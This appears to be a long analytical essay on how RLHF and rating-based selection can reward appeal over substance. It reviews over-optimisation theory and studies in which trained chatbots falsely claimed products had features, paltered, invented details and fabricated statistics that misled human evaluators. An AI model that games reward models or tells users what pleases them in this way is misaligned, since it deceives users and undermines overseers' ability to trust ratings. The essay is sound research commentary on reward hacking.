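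A person can still check whether the conviction outlasts the mood, and whether it fits other moral judgements they are not prepared to give up. Chappell does not seem to want epiphanies to replace this kind of reflection. In *Reply to Commentators* (2023), she answers a critic who asks whether she wants to demolish systematic moral theory or add to it. She would rather "see some new things, and see some old things in a new light" than demolish it.

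### Kitsch

A text can be clear, sincere and even true, and still lack depth because it gives readers only what they already had. Such work is usually called kitsch. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Koller, 2025) draws on the philosopher Tomas Kulka to identify three features of kitsch. It appeals to a stock emotion, its subject is instantly recognisable, and it does not substantially enrich our inner life with respect to that subject. Koller's example is an Austrian postcard from 1901 of children having a pillow fight, which immediately reminds everyone of a happy childhood without teaching them anything about childhood.

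Kitsch is almost the reverse of pseudo-profound bullshit. A reader has to search for a meaning in "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty", while the meaning of a kitsch postcard is obvious. The postcard's message could be restated in plain words, and no test for unclear text would catch it, but it still fails because it leaves its audience unchanged.

Koller, a researcher at Saarland University, argues that language models produce kitsch when they write poems. He assumes they have no artistic intention or inner life to convey. Their initial training makes conventional wording more probable, and RLHF then gives the result mass appeal. His example is an AI-generated poem in the style of Lord Byron, which he describes as recognisably Byronic but made up of shallow tropes.

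We cannot tell from one poem how often this happens. Conventional form does not make a work kitsch, since most sonnets are conventional in form and are not kitsch. The claim about intention matters less than it seems to, because a person made the postcard and it is still kitsch. The point about RLHF matters more, because if raters reward emotions they recognise at once, training on their ratings will favour kitsch even if every rater is honest and every sentence is clear.

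## Why selecting for ratings can favour appearance over substance

Koller's claim that RLHF favours kitsch is one case of a more general argument. It applies whenever developers select text by its ratings, whether they train a chatbot on the ratings or just keep its best-rated answers. The argument has four premises:

1. Raters respond partly to how a text makes them feel.
2. A text can produce those feelings without substance.
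3. Optimisation finds whatever raises the rating most cheaply.
4. Raters do not correct the error in time.

If all four hold, a chatbot under enough pressure to score well will gain appeal faster than substance, and may even lose substance.

### Objections to the premises

The experiments on fluency and insight support the claim that feelings affect ratings, and some of those feelings may not come from the text. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing chatbots, warns that a faster answer may seem more fluent or reliable regardless of its content.

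Developers could hire experts to rate answers. A chemist with an hour can check a proposed synthesis, and her rating will depend much less on the prose. But experts are too slow to rate every answer during training, so a developer still needs a model to predict their ratings. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained such a model on scores from a language model acting as the expert. In every round, the chatbot over-optimised within 200 training steps, meaning that further gains in the predicted score no longer reflected the expert's opinion. Fresh expert scores corrected the predictor, but the chatbot soon over-optimised again. A predictor that also learned from the expert's written comments was more resistant to over-optimisation.

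Selecting for ratings can favour appearance over substance even when raters aren't easily impressed, because the reward model that predicts their ratings can favour features that they don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Across these features, the correlation with people's preferences was slightly negative (r = −.12), but the correlation with a reward model's preferences was positive (r = +.36). For jargon and vagueness, reward models' preferences differed from those of the majority of people on more than half of the pairs. The training data may partly explain this, because when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and a reward model can turn a slight tendency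 like this into a consistent preference.

An objection to the second premise is that people who understand a subject tend to explain it better, so a rater who rewards clear writing will often reward understanding too. But clarity can become a less reliable sign of understanding when writers aim at clarity itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a similar example with length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

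No program can check whether an essay is deep, but where a program can check the answer, the easiest way to raise the score may be to get the answer right. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from three series of public models, examined at successive stages of training. Headings, lists and similar formatting became more common when developers trained the models on preferences, then stayed level in the last stage, which used verifiable rewards.

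Selecting for ratings may let a fault persist without spreading if the fault doesn't affect the rating. Wang and colleagues found that their reward models neither penalised nor rewarded answers that agreed with a user's mistake, and training left this kind of flattery about as common as before.

Developers can also correct errors as they appear by collecting new ratings and training a new reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. New ratings don't help if the raters keep making the same mistake. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, points out that annotators can all agree and still be wrong, because they share biases or ignore the same evidence.

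Regular audits are more promising. Wang and colleagues had more accurate reward models check a random share of a chatbot's answers and penalise it for undeserved reward. When they audited 20% of answers with a small penalty, AI judges preferred the chatbot's final answers to those it gave before this training 71% of the time. The figure was 67% when they audited 2% of answers with a penalty ten times as large, and also 67% with no audits. This shows that correction can work if a better judge is available, but such a judge is hard to find for texts whose substance is hard to check.

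### Choosing the best of 100 texts

A simple model shows how much substance is lost when people select texts by rating. Suppose a text's rating is the sum of its substance and its appeal. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer generates 100 texts and keeps the one with the highest rating.

If the developer could see substance directly, the chosen text would have a substance of about 2.5 on average, because the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle. Ratings have a larger standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, so the top rating is about 3.5. Substance and appeal contribute equally to the spread in ratings, so on average each makes up half of the top rating, and the chosen text has a substance of about 1.8.

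Now suppose appeal has a standard deviation of 2. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 4, while that of substance is still 1. The top rating rises to about 5.6, but substance accounts for only a fifth of it, or about 1.1. Gao and colleagues prove the general rule for this case. When the averages are zero, the expected substance of a text with rating R is:

R × Var(substance) / (Var(substance) + Var(appeal))

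Selection still raises substance in both versions of the model. An average text has a substance of 0, and selecting from 10,000 texts instead of 100 raises the chosen text's substance from 1.8 to 2.7 in one version and from 1.1 to 1.7 in the other. The reader gets a better text than a random one, though its rating overstates the improvement. So raters can respond strongly to appeal without selection making texts any emptier. Substance stalls or falls only if something else goes wrong.

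### Heavy tails

One possibility is that appeal sometimes takes extreme values, as wealth does. The richest person in a town may own more than everyone else combined, while the tallest is only slightly taller than the next tallest. Wealth is therefore said to have heavy tails, whereas height has light tails, like a bell curve.

A text can reach a rating of 10 with 5 of substance and 5 of appeal, or with 10 of appeal and no substance. If both qualities follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the balanced text is about 70 billion times as likely, because two fairly rare events are far more likely together than one extremely rare event. But if substance still follows a bell curve and high levels of appeal are less rare, so that doubling the level makes it only 16 times less likely, the text with no substance is about 17,000 times as likely as the balanced one. Nearly all of the highest-rated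 texts will then be ordinary in substance but extremely appealing.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If appeal has much heavier tails than substance and is independent of it, the average substance of the texts that reach the required rating falls back to the average of all texts as that rating rises. If appeal has sufficiently light tails and substance has no upper limit, the average substance of the selected texts rises without limit.

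Kwa and colleagues also show that RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model may not help. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a chatbot could get an enormous average reward by using a trick very rarely, while hardly drifting and giving no better answers than before.

Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues gave one reward model 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the scores looked roughly like a bell curve. Scores for 30,000 strings of random words and word fragments were less clear for this model, but looked light-tailed for another. They also searched for strings with extreme scores and found none that scored high enough to cause the failure. The search could not cover every possible text, and the tests measured the scores of two fairly small reward models, not the reactions of human readers. Heavy tails therefore remain a possible cause that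 has not been established.

### Appeal at the expense of substance

Making an answer more appealing can also directly reduce its substance. An honest answer to a medical question might need three qualifications, each of which makes it less striking. If a chatbot can make its answers more appealing by leaving out such qualifications, appeal and substance will be negatively correlated.

The selection model can include this. If r is the correlation between substance and appeal, and a is the standard deviation of appeal, the best-rated of 100 texts has an average substance of:

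2.5 × (1 + r × a) / √(1 + a² + 2 × r × a)

| Standard deviation of appeal | Correlation with substance | Substance of the best-rated text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

In the third row, the optimistic case, clarity goes with truth, and that correlation largely makes up for the wide spread in appeal. In the fourth row, selection doesn't improve substance. In the last row it lowers substance, so a larger batch would produce a winner with even less. Selection lowers substance only if appeal varies more widely than substance and the negative correlation between them is strong enough. A slight trade-off would reduce the benefit of selection without reversing it.

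*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes what looks like such a reversal in a model trained to answer legal questions. The model's reward climbed during training, but its accuracy on 320 other questions fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Its "Confidence Theater Score", a measure of how lawyerly an answer looks, rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The paper calls this behaviour strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy probably comes from the model avoiding definite answers.

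Optimising for ratings may improve quality at first and reduce it only later. For example, adding detail improves a two-line answer but can ruin one that is already long. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a case with only five possible outputs, in which the reward model overrates two poor ones that are rare at first. Optimisation initially raises the true score from 0.31 to about 0.67, but as it continues, the true score falls to about 0.40.

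Selecting for ratings can fail even when appeal averages out to zero at every level of substance. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, raters judge excellent and terrible texts accurately but make large random errors about mediocre ones. The highest ratings then go to mediocre texts that raters happened to overrate, and no amount of further selection will produce an excellent one. This could easily happen with difficult subjects if raters recognise the best and worst answers but judge the rest by feeling alone.

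### Typicality bias

These models do not specify what makes text appealing. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that familiarity is part of it. They argue that annotators favour typical text because people tend to like and believe what is familiar and easy to read. They call this typicality bias, and use it to explain why chatbots trained on preferences often repeat nearly the same answer. For example, a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may answer each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

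They write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a language model gives to the answer before any training on preferences. Such a model has learned to predict ordinary text, so a high probability means typical wording. α is the weight of typicality in the rating. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

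To estimate α, the researchers used a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct for the same prompt, the more probable answer was usually rated more helpful. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its typicality relative to its rival was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below. In four other datasets, five language models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

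A small α can have a large effect after training. Let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting. If training finds the best possible compromise between reward and penalty, the chatbot's probability of giving an answer is proportional to:

π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but the starting model is twice as likely to tell the first. If α is zero, γ is 1 and the chatbot keeps the ratio of 2 to 1. If α is twice β, γ is 3 and the ratio becomes 2³, or 8 to 1. If α is nine times β, γ is 10 and the ratio is 1,024 to 1, so the chatbot will almost never tell the second joke. We cannot put the estimate of 0.57 directly into this formula, because it is based on the average probability per word or word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

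The evidence shows that raters prefer typical text, but it is less clear that this preference is a bias. *Verbalized Sampling* compares answers matched for correctness but not for clarity or completeness. A well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case a rater who prefers it has made no mistake. The paper also does not measure how familiar or easy to read the annotators found the answers, so the connection with fluency is plausible but untested.

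Ratings may also not be the main reason chatbots write predictably. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had two families of models write short stories at successive stages of training. Measured with an outside model, the stories became 9% less surprising in one family and 25% less in the other after the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training did not reduce the surprise further. Measured with each family's own fully trained model, the stories did become more familiar after preference training, so ratings may have strengthened a style the models had already acquired. When the models had to choose the better of two stories, training barely increased their preference for the more predictable one.

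### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before quality suffers. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models and tracked its gold score.

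The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the curve:

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

For reinforcement learning, the curve was R(d) = d × (α − β × log d). (These α and β are different from those in the typicality formulas.) If α were 1 and β were 0.25 in the best-of-N curve, for example, the gold score would peak at d = 2 and return to its starting value at d = 4. The score would therefore be highest when choosing the best of about 150 answers, and the benefit would be gone when choosing the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly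 predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. The simple selection model cannot explain why the gold score fell, because independent errors that follow a bell curve only slow the improvement. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that the chatbot moved towards answers unlike any the reward model had been trained on. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the errors depended on quality, so that the answers with the most inflated scores tended to be bad.

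*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that, in theory, the impact of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as developers relax the penalty for drifting from the original model.

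More ratings help, but the gains grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons used to train a reward model from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable improvement in the gold score grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the relationship were exact, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the improvement by only about 40%. Much like the selection model above, their theory treats training as choosing among random draws from a bell curve with imperfect information, and its predicted curve fitted their data closely.

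Wang and colleagues trained four combinations of chatbots and reward models to measure how much of the gain in reward was genuine. They used the usual penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off but did not collapse, and it fell only slightly under a looser penalty. All the models had one to two billion parameters, so these percentages may not apply to the much larger models that companies release.

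The researchers also tested what the chatbots had learned to do for the extra reward. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details. When asked about studies, laws, novels and towns that did not exist, chatbots trained on it invented details 97–100% of the time, up from 83–95% before that training. The other reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Chatbots trained on it invented details in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Neither reward model checked facts, and each chatbot learned to produce whatever its reward model scored highly.

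Most of these experiments used another reward model, the gold model, as the standard for judging answers. They can therefore measure how badly one model predicts another, but not how often people are wrong about what they read. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labellers may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If human raters consistently overrate confident prose, a gold model trained on their choices may do the same. The scores it gives could then keep rising while the answers became less true.

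## Training chatbots on approval: what the experiments found

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether a chatbot becomes less truthful as its ratings rise. Two groups have used such questions. One trained a shopping assistant to please its customers, and the other trained models to defend their answers in a reading test and to write computer programs. The shopping result has held up so far, though it needs careful interpretation. Other researchers have found serious faults in the reading experiment.

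### The shopping assistant

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that helps customers choose among three products, such as televisions or vacuum cleaners. The customer needs one particular feature, such as a filter for fine dust, but sees only the prices and has to ask the chatbot about anything else. The chatbot's instructions include a table of eight features for each product, with some entries marked "not specified".

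The researchers took 1,200 of these scenarios and wrote three versions of each, which differed in one fact. In one version the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it lacked the feature, and in the third the table did not specify. They picked the cheapest product because customers would most like to hear that it had the feature. Another language model then read each reply and recorded whether the chatbot had said the product had the feature, said it didn't, or left the question open.

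The table gives the results for a chatbot based on Llama-3-8b, before and after training on customer satisfaction, as percentages of replies.

| What the chatbot's table showed | Said yes: before | after | Left it open: before | after | Said no: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 62.3 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
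| Lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 | 26.3 | 6.3 | 61.9 | 25.8 |

When a product lacked a feature, the trained chatbot still claimed about two-thirds of the time that the product had it, although the correct answer was in its instructions. When the instructions did not specify whether the product had the feature, the chatbot's claims could have been true, but it had no grounds for them. An older model, Llama-2-7b, changed similarly. Its unfounded claims rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was unspecified and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was missing.

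Liang and colleagues conclude that the training inflated claims more when the truth was unknown, which holds for the odds of an unfounded "yes" but not for the percentage. The odds rose about 21-fold for unspecified features and 16-fold for missing ones. The percentage quadrupled for unspecified features and rose almost sixfold for missing ones.

### Who supplied the satisfaction ratings

The chatbots came from another project by the same group, which *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes. During training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It chose a product or left without one, compared the service in two conversations and picked the one it preferred. The researchers trained the chatbots on about 10,000 of these comparisons. This is RLHF with an AI judge in place of the person, so the experiment tests training on simulated approval.

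The simulated customer gave its rating before finding out whether the product had the feature. The rating therefore depended on what the customer expected from the purchase, which the chatbot's answer had shaped. An honest "no" lowered the rating immediately, and the chatbot could avoid this by falsely saying "yes".

After training, more than 80% of the chatbot's replies got the top satisfaction rating of 5. The researchers also scored how well each customer had actually done. Someone who bought nothing scored 0, and someone who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price at which the feature was available divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $400 when $300 would have been enough scored 0.75. As training went on, satisfaction kept rising but the average score fell below zero, which means that customers did worse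 on average than if they had bought nothing.

*RLHS* also describes a test with 200 people, half of whom used a chatbot trained on immediate approval and half one trained on ratings given after the outcome was known. The first group rated their chatbot's service 3.74 out of 5 on average, but this fell to 2.65 when they learned whether their purchase met the requirement. This group's average score was −0.16, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64%. People were evidently satisfied with bad advice, much as the simulated customer was. But nobody used the original chatbot, so we can't tell from this test how much worse training on approval made the advice.

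### The Bullshit Index

A chatbot that says a product has a feature it lacks might have misread its table. To distinguish such mistakes from indifference to the truth, which is Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, Liang and colleagues compared what the chatbot told the customer with its answer to a direct question.

They asked the model, as a multiple-choice question, whether the product had the feature. The probability it gave to "yes" served as its belief, p, between 0 and 1. Its claim to the customer, y, was 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The Bullshit Index (BI) is then:

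BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q × (1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief about products that the chatbot said had the feature, and μ₀ is the average belief about those it said lacked it. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that were "yes". r is the ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0.

Suppose four sellers each have to describe four products, and all of them hold the same beliefs:

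| Belief that the product has the feature | Honest seller | Eager seller | Careless seller | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 0.2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Correlation (r)** | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.99 |
| **Bullshit Index** | 0.01 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.01 |

For the eager seller, μ₁ is 0.63, μ₀ is 0.1, σ is 0.35 and q is 0.75, which gives a correlation of 0.65. The careless seller's claims have no relation to belief, so that seller's index is at its maximum. The liar's index is as low as the honest seller's, which fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting.

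Training on satisfaction raised the chatbot's index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), a little less than the difference between the honest and eager sellers. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model could still answer questions about the products correctly when asked, but reported that information less reliably.

The index is undefined for a seller who says "yes" to everything, because there is then no μ₀. The researchers acknowledge that the probability of a single word may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

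A high score is also hard to interpret when a model's beliefs hardly vary. On a different set of scenarios, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.987 and 0.952, which would normally indicate almost complete indifference. The researchers had kept only scenarios whose instructions contained an unfavourable fact, such as a fund's high risk, and then measured whether the model believed the fact and disclosed it. If a model believes nearly all of these facts, the correlation can be close to zero whatever it tells the customer. The comparison before and after training is more informative because its scenarios included both good and bad news.

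Cramér's V is a simpler statistic that avoids the problem of measuring beliefs. It measures how closely two sets of categories are related, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). The association between what the table showed and what the chatbot claimed fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

### Empty rhetoric and misleading truths

Liang and colleagues also had an AI judge look for four kinds of bullshit in the chatbot's replies. One of them is paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. In one scenario, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine dust. Two models had one, at $302 and $363. A third cost $268, but its filter was "not specified". The original chatbot recommended the $302 model. After training, it recommended the $268 model as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement". That was true, but the chatbot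 did not mention that the filter was unspecified or that the $302 model certainly had the right one.

The researchers then estimated how much each kind of bullshit changed the customer's score when the other three stayed the same:

| Kind | Meaning | Increase with training | Effect on score before training | Effect on score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Persuasive language without content | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
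| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid commitment | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

The increases are apparently in percentage points. Empty rhetoric became much more common but did not measurably harm buyers. Paltering became the most harmful of the four. Its effect after training was −0.89, nearly as large as the difference between buying nothing and buying a product without the required feature.

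The harm figures are less reliable than the counts of false claims. Paltering is presumably most common when the product lacks the feature, which is also when a purchase goes badly, so some of the harm attributed to the wording may come from the missing feature. The paper describes the buyers as human, but it takes its measure from *RLHS*, where a language model made most of the purchases.

It also makes sense that empty rhetoric did little harm in the shopping experiment. A customer who needs a HEPA filter can ignore a sentence about style and charm, because the purchase depends on whether the product has one. A reader who wants to understand consciousness has no similar fact to check, so if the answer is all rhetoric, they learn nothing and won't discover this later. The shopping experiment could not measure that loss.

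### Outside the shop

The effects were much smaller in conversations unlike those in training. Liang and colleagues wrote 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, including financial advisers and dating coaches. Training on shopping raised each of the four kinds of bullshit by 8 to 10 points in these scenarios. On political questions, the increases ranged from about 4 points for paltering to 10 for weasel words. *RLHS* reports that on TrustLLM, a general set of tests, the chatbot's average score for avoiding invented content fell from 0.44 to 0.43, and its rate of siding with the user's stated preference rose from 68.5% to 70%.

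Prompting can also produce this kind of text. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to serve both the user and a company with its own interests, unverified claims rose by 26.1 points and empty rhetoric by 16. Asking it to reason in writing before answering raised empty rhetoric by 20.9 points. In some of the scenarios, sales talk is almost part of the task. In one, the chatbot has to sell a red car whose engine misfires. GPT-4o-mini praised the "vibrant color" but also mentioned the misfires.

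### Can people recognise bullshit?

To check the AI judge, Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to read one reply each and decide whether it contained a specified one of the four kinds. There were 30 replies, and ten people judged each reply for each kind. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much the participants agreed with each other. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

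| Kind | Agreement among people (alpha) | AI judge matched the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 70% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 90% |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 70% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 83.3% |

People hardly agreed with one another, and on weasel words their agreement was little better than chance. The AI judge's 83.3% match with the majority on weasel words is less impressive than it looks, because most replies contained some, so a judge that always answered "yes" would often match too. Where at least eight of the ten people agreed, the AI judge always gave the same answer as they did, but those were the easy cases. In a further study, 300 people read the AI judge's reasoning before giving their own opinion, and they agreed with it 89% to 96% of the time. The researchers accept that the reasoning probably influenced their answers.

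So the increases in rhetoric and paltering depend on one AI judge's reading of categories that people apply inconsistently. The finding about false product claims does not have this weakness, since deciding whether a reply says "yes, it has the filter" takes much less judgement. Because agreement on paltering is low, a developer who asked ordinary raters to penalise it would also get very noisy training data.

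### Convincing people of wrong answers

The shopping chatbots learned from a simulated customer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the more worrying possibility that a trained model becomes better at convincing real people of wrong answers without its developers intending it.

One task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The model had to choose between two answers to a question about the passage and argue for its choice. In the other task, it had to write a program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem. The researchers could therefore check whether each answer was correct.

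They trained models of about 7 billion parameters with three different rewards:

- For the reading test, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of earlier answers and arguments.
- Also for the reading test, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.
- For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers had found that their evaluators usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, and this reward imitated them.

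People then judged the models' answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
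|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' errors, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' errors, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy hardly improved. The evaluators' approval rate for wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the task-specific reward, and by 18.3 points on the programming task. Wen and colleagues calculated these two figures using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot come from a change in which questions it failed.

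The reading evaluators had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage, which takes most people well over ten minutes to read. Even before the chatbot was trained, they were wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After it was trained with the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time.

The researchers ruled out two simple explanations: that a few gullible people caused the result, and that evaluators tried less hard. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after the model was trained. Evaluators still used their full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540).

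Evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant, while the trained model's looked authoritative. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was clearer, and the evaluator found an error and rejected it.

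In a follow-up, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators much less often than after training on the flawed rewards. In the reading test, the arguments became unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure". This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than further training itself.

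### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this work but became suspicious when they looked at its code. They published their criticisms in ICLR's blog track as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they repeated the training for the reading test with the general reward, the chatbot gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions. A model that could read the passages and was trying to answer correctly would not favour one letter so heavily.

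Chandna and colleagues found two causes. One is that the code gave the chatbot only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because the Llama 2 model could take in only 4,096 tokens, but the code cut far more than necessary. When the researchers used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question.

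The other cause is that the reward models were not given the story. They received only the question, the two options and the chatbot's argument, so they had no way to check the argument they were scoring. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the stories.

These faults left the chatbot little to learn except persuasion. It usually could not work out the right answer, and if it happened to find it, the reward model could not identify it as correct. An argument with convincing invented quotations would score higher than an admission that the passage had been cut off. The rise in approval is therefore unsurprising, but correctness could hardly have improved in this experiment.

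The programming task had milder faults. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off before the end, so the model sometimes had to solve a problem it had seen only part of. Its programs also could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that evaluators found hard to read. The critics suspect this explains some of the result, but would be surprised if it explained most of it.

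### What changed in the re-run

Chandna and colleagues corrected the faults in one of the three settings, the reading test with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the chatbot and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also had the chatbot reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. When the critics removed the full stories again but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the stories.

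They say that "reward hacking" had already disappeared in this last run, meaning that accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. That definition is narrow, because the reward still rose while the answers barely improved, which is close to what Wen and colleagues had reported. The run does suggest that whether accuracy declines depends on the details of the model and its instructions.

The critics did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. They also did not re-run the programming task or the reading test with the task-specific reward. They cite a tight academic budget, as each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days. They expect the task-specific setting to have the same problem, since its reward model lacked the stories too.

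The missing human test matters because a chatbot could become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become more convincing, and nobody has measured whether this happens. Suppose the corrected training had raised approval of wrong answers as much as the original did, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, 51 of every 100 answers would be wrong, and evaluators would accept about 24 of them. After training, 28 would be wrong, and evaluators would accept about 20. People would be misled slightly less often overall, but each wrong answer would be harder to catch.

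### The original researchers' reply

The original team says the reward models' flaws were part of the design. The reward model without the story was meant to represent real evaluators who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. The researchers did not tell the chatbot to deceive anyone or explicitly reward it for doing so. They add that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that companies with less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic may still face the problem. They see the difference between intended and unintended deception as a matter of degree.

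The point about evaluators is partly right, because people do rate answers they cannot check, and a reward model that learns from them will have the same weakness. But the evaluators in the experiment had the passage and three minutes to use it, while the reward model had no passage. Chandna and colleagues also point out that in the earlier research the team modelled its design on, judges without the full story had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

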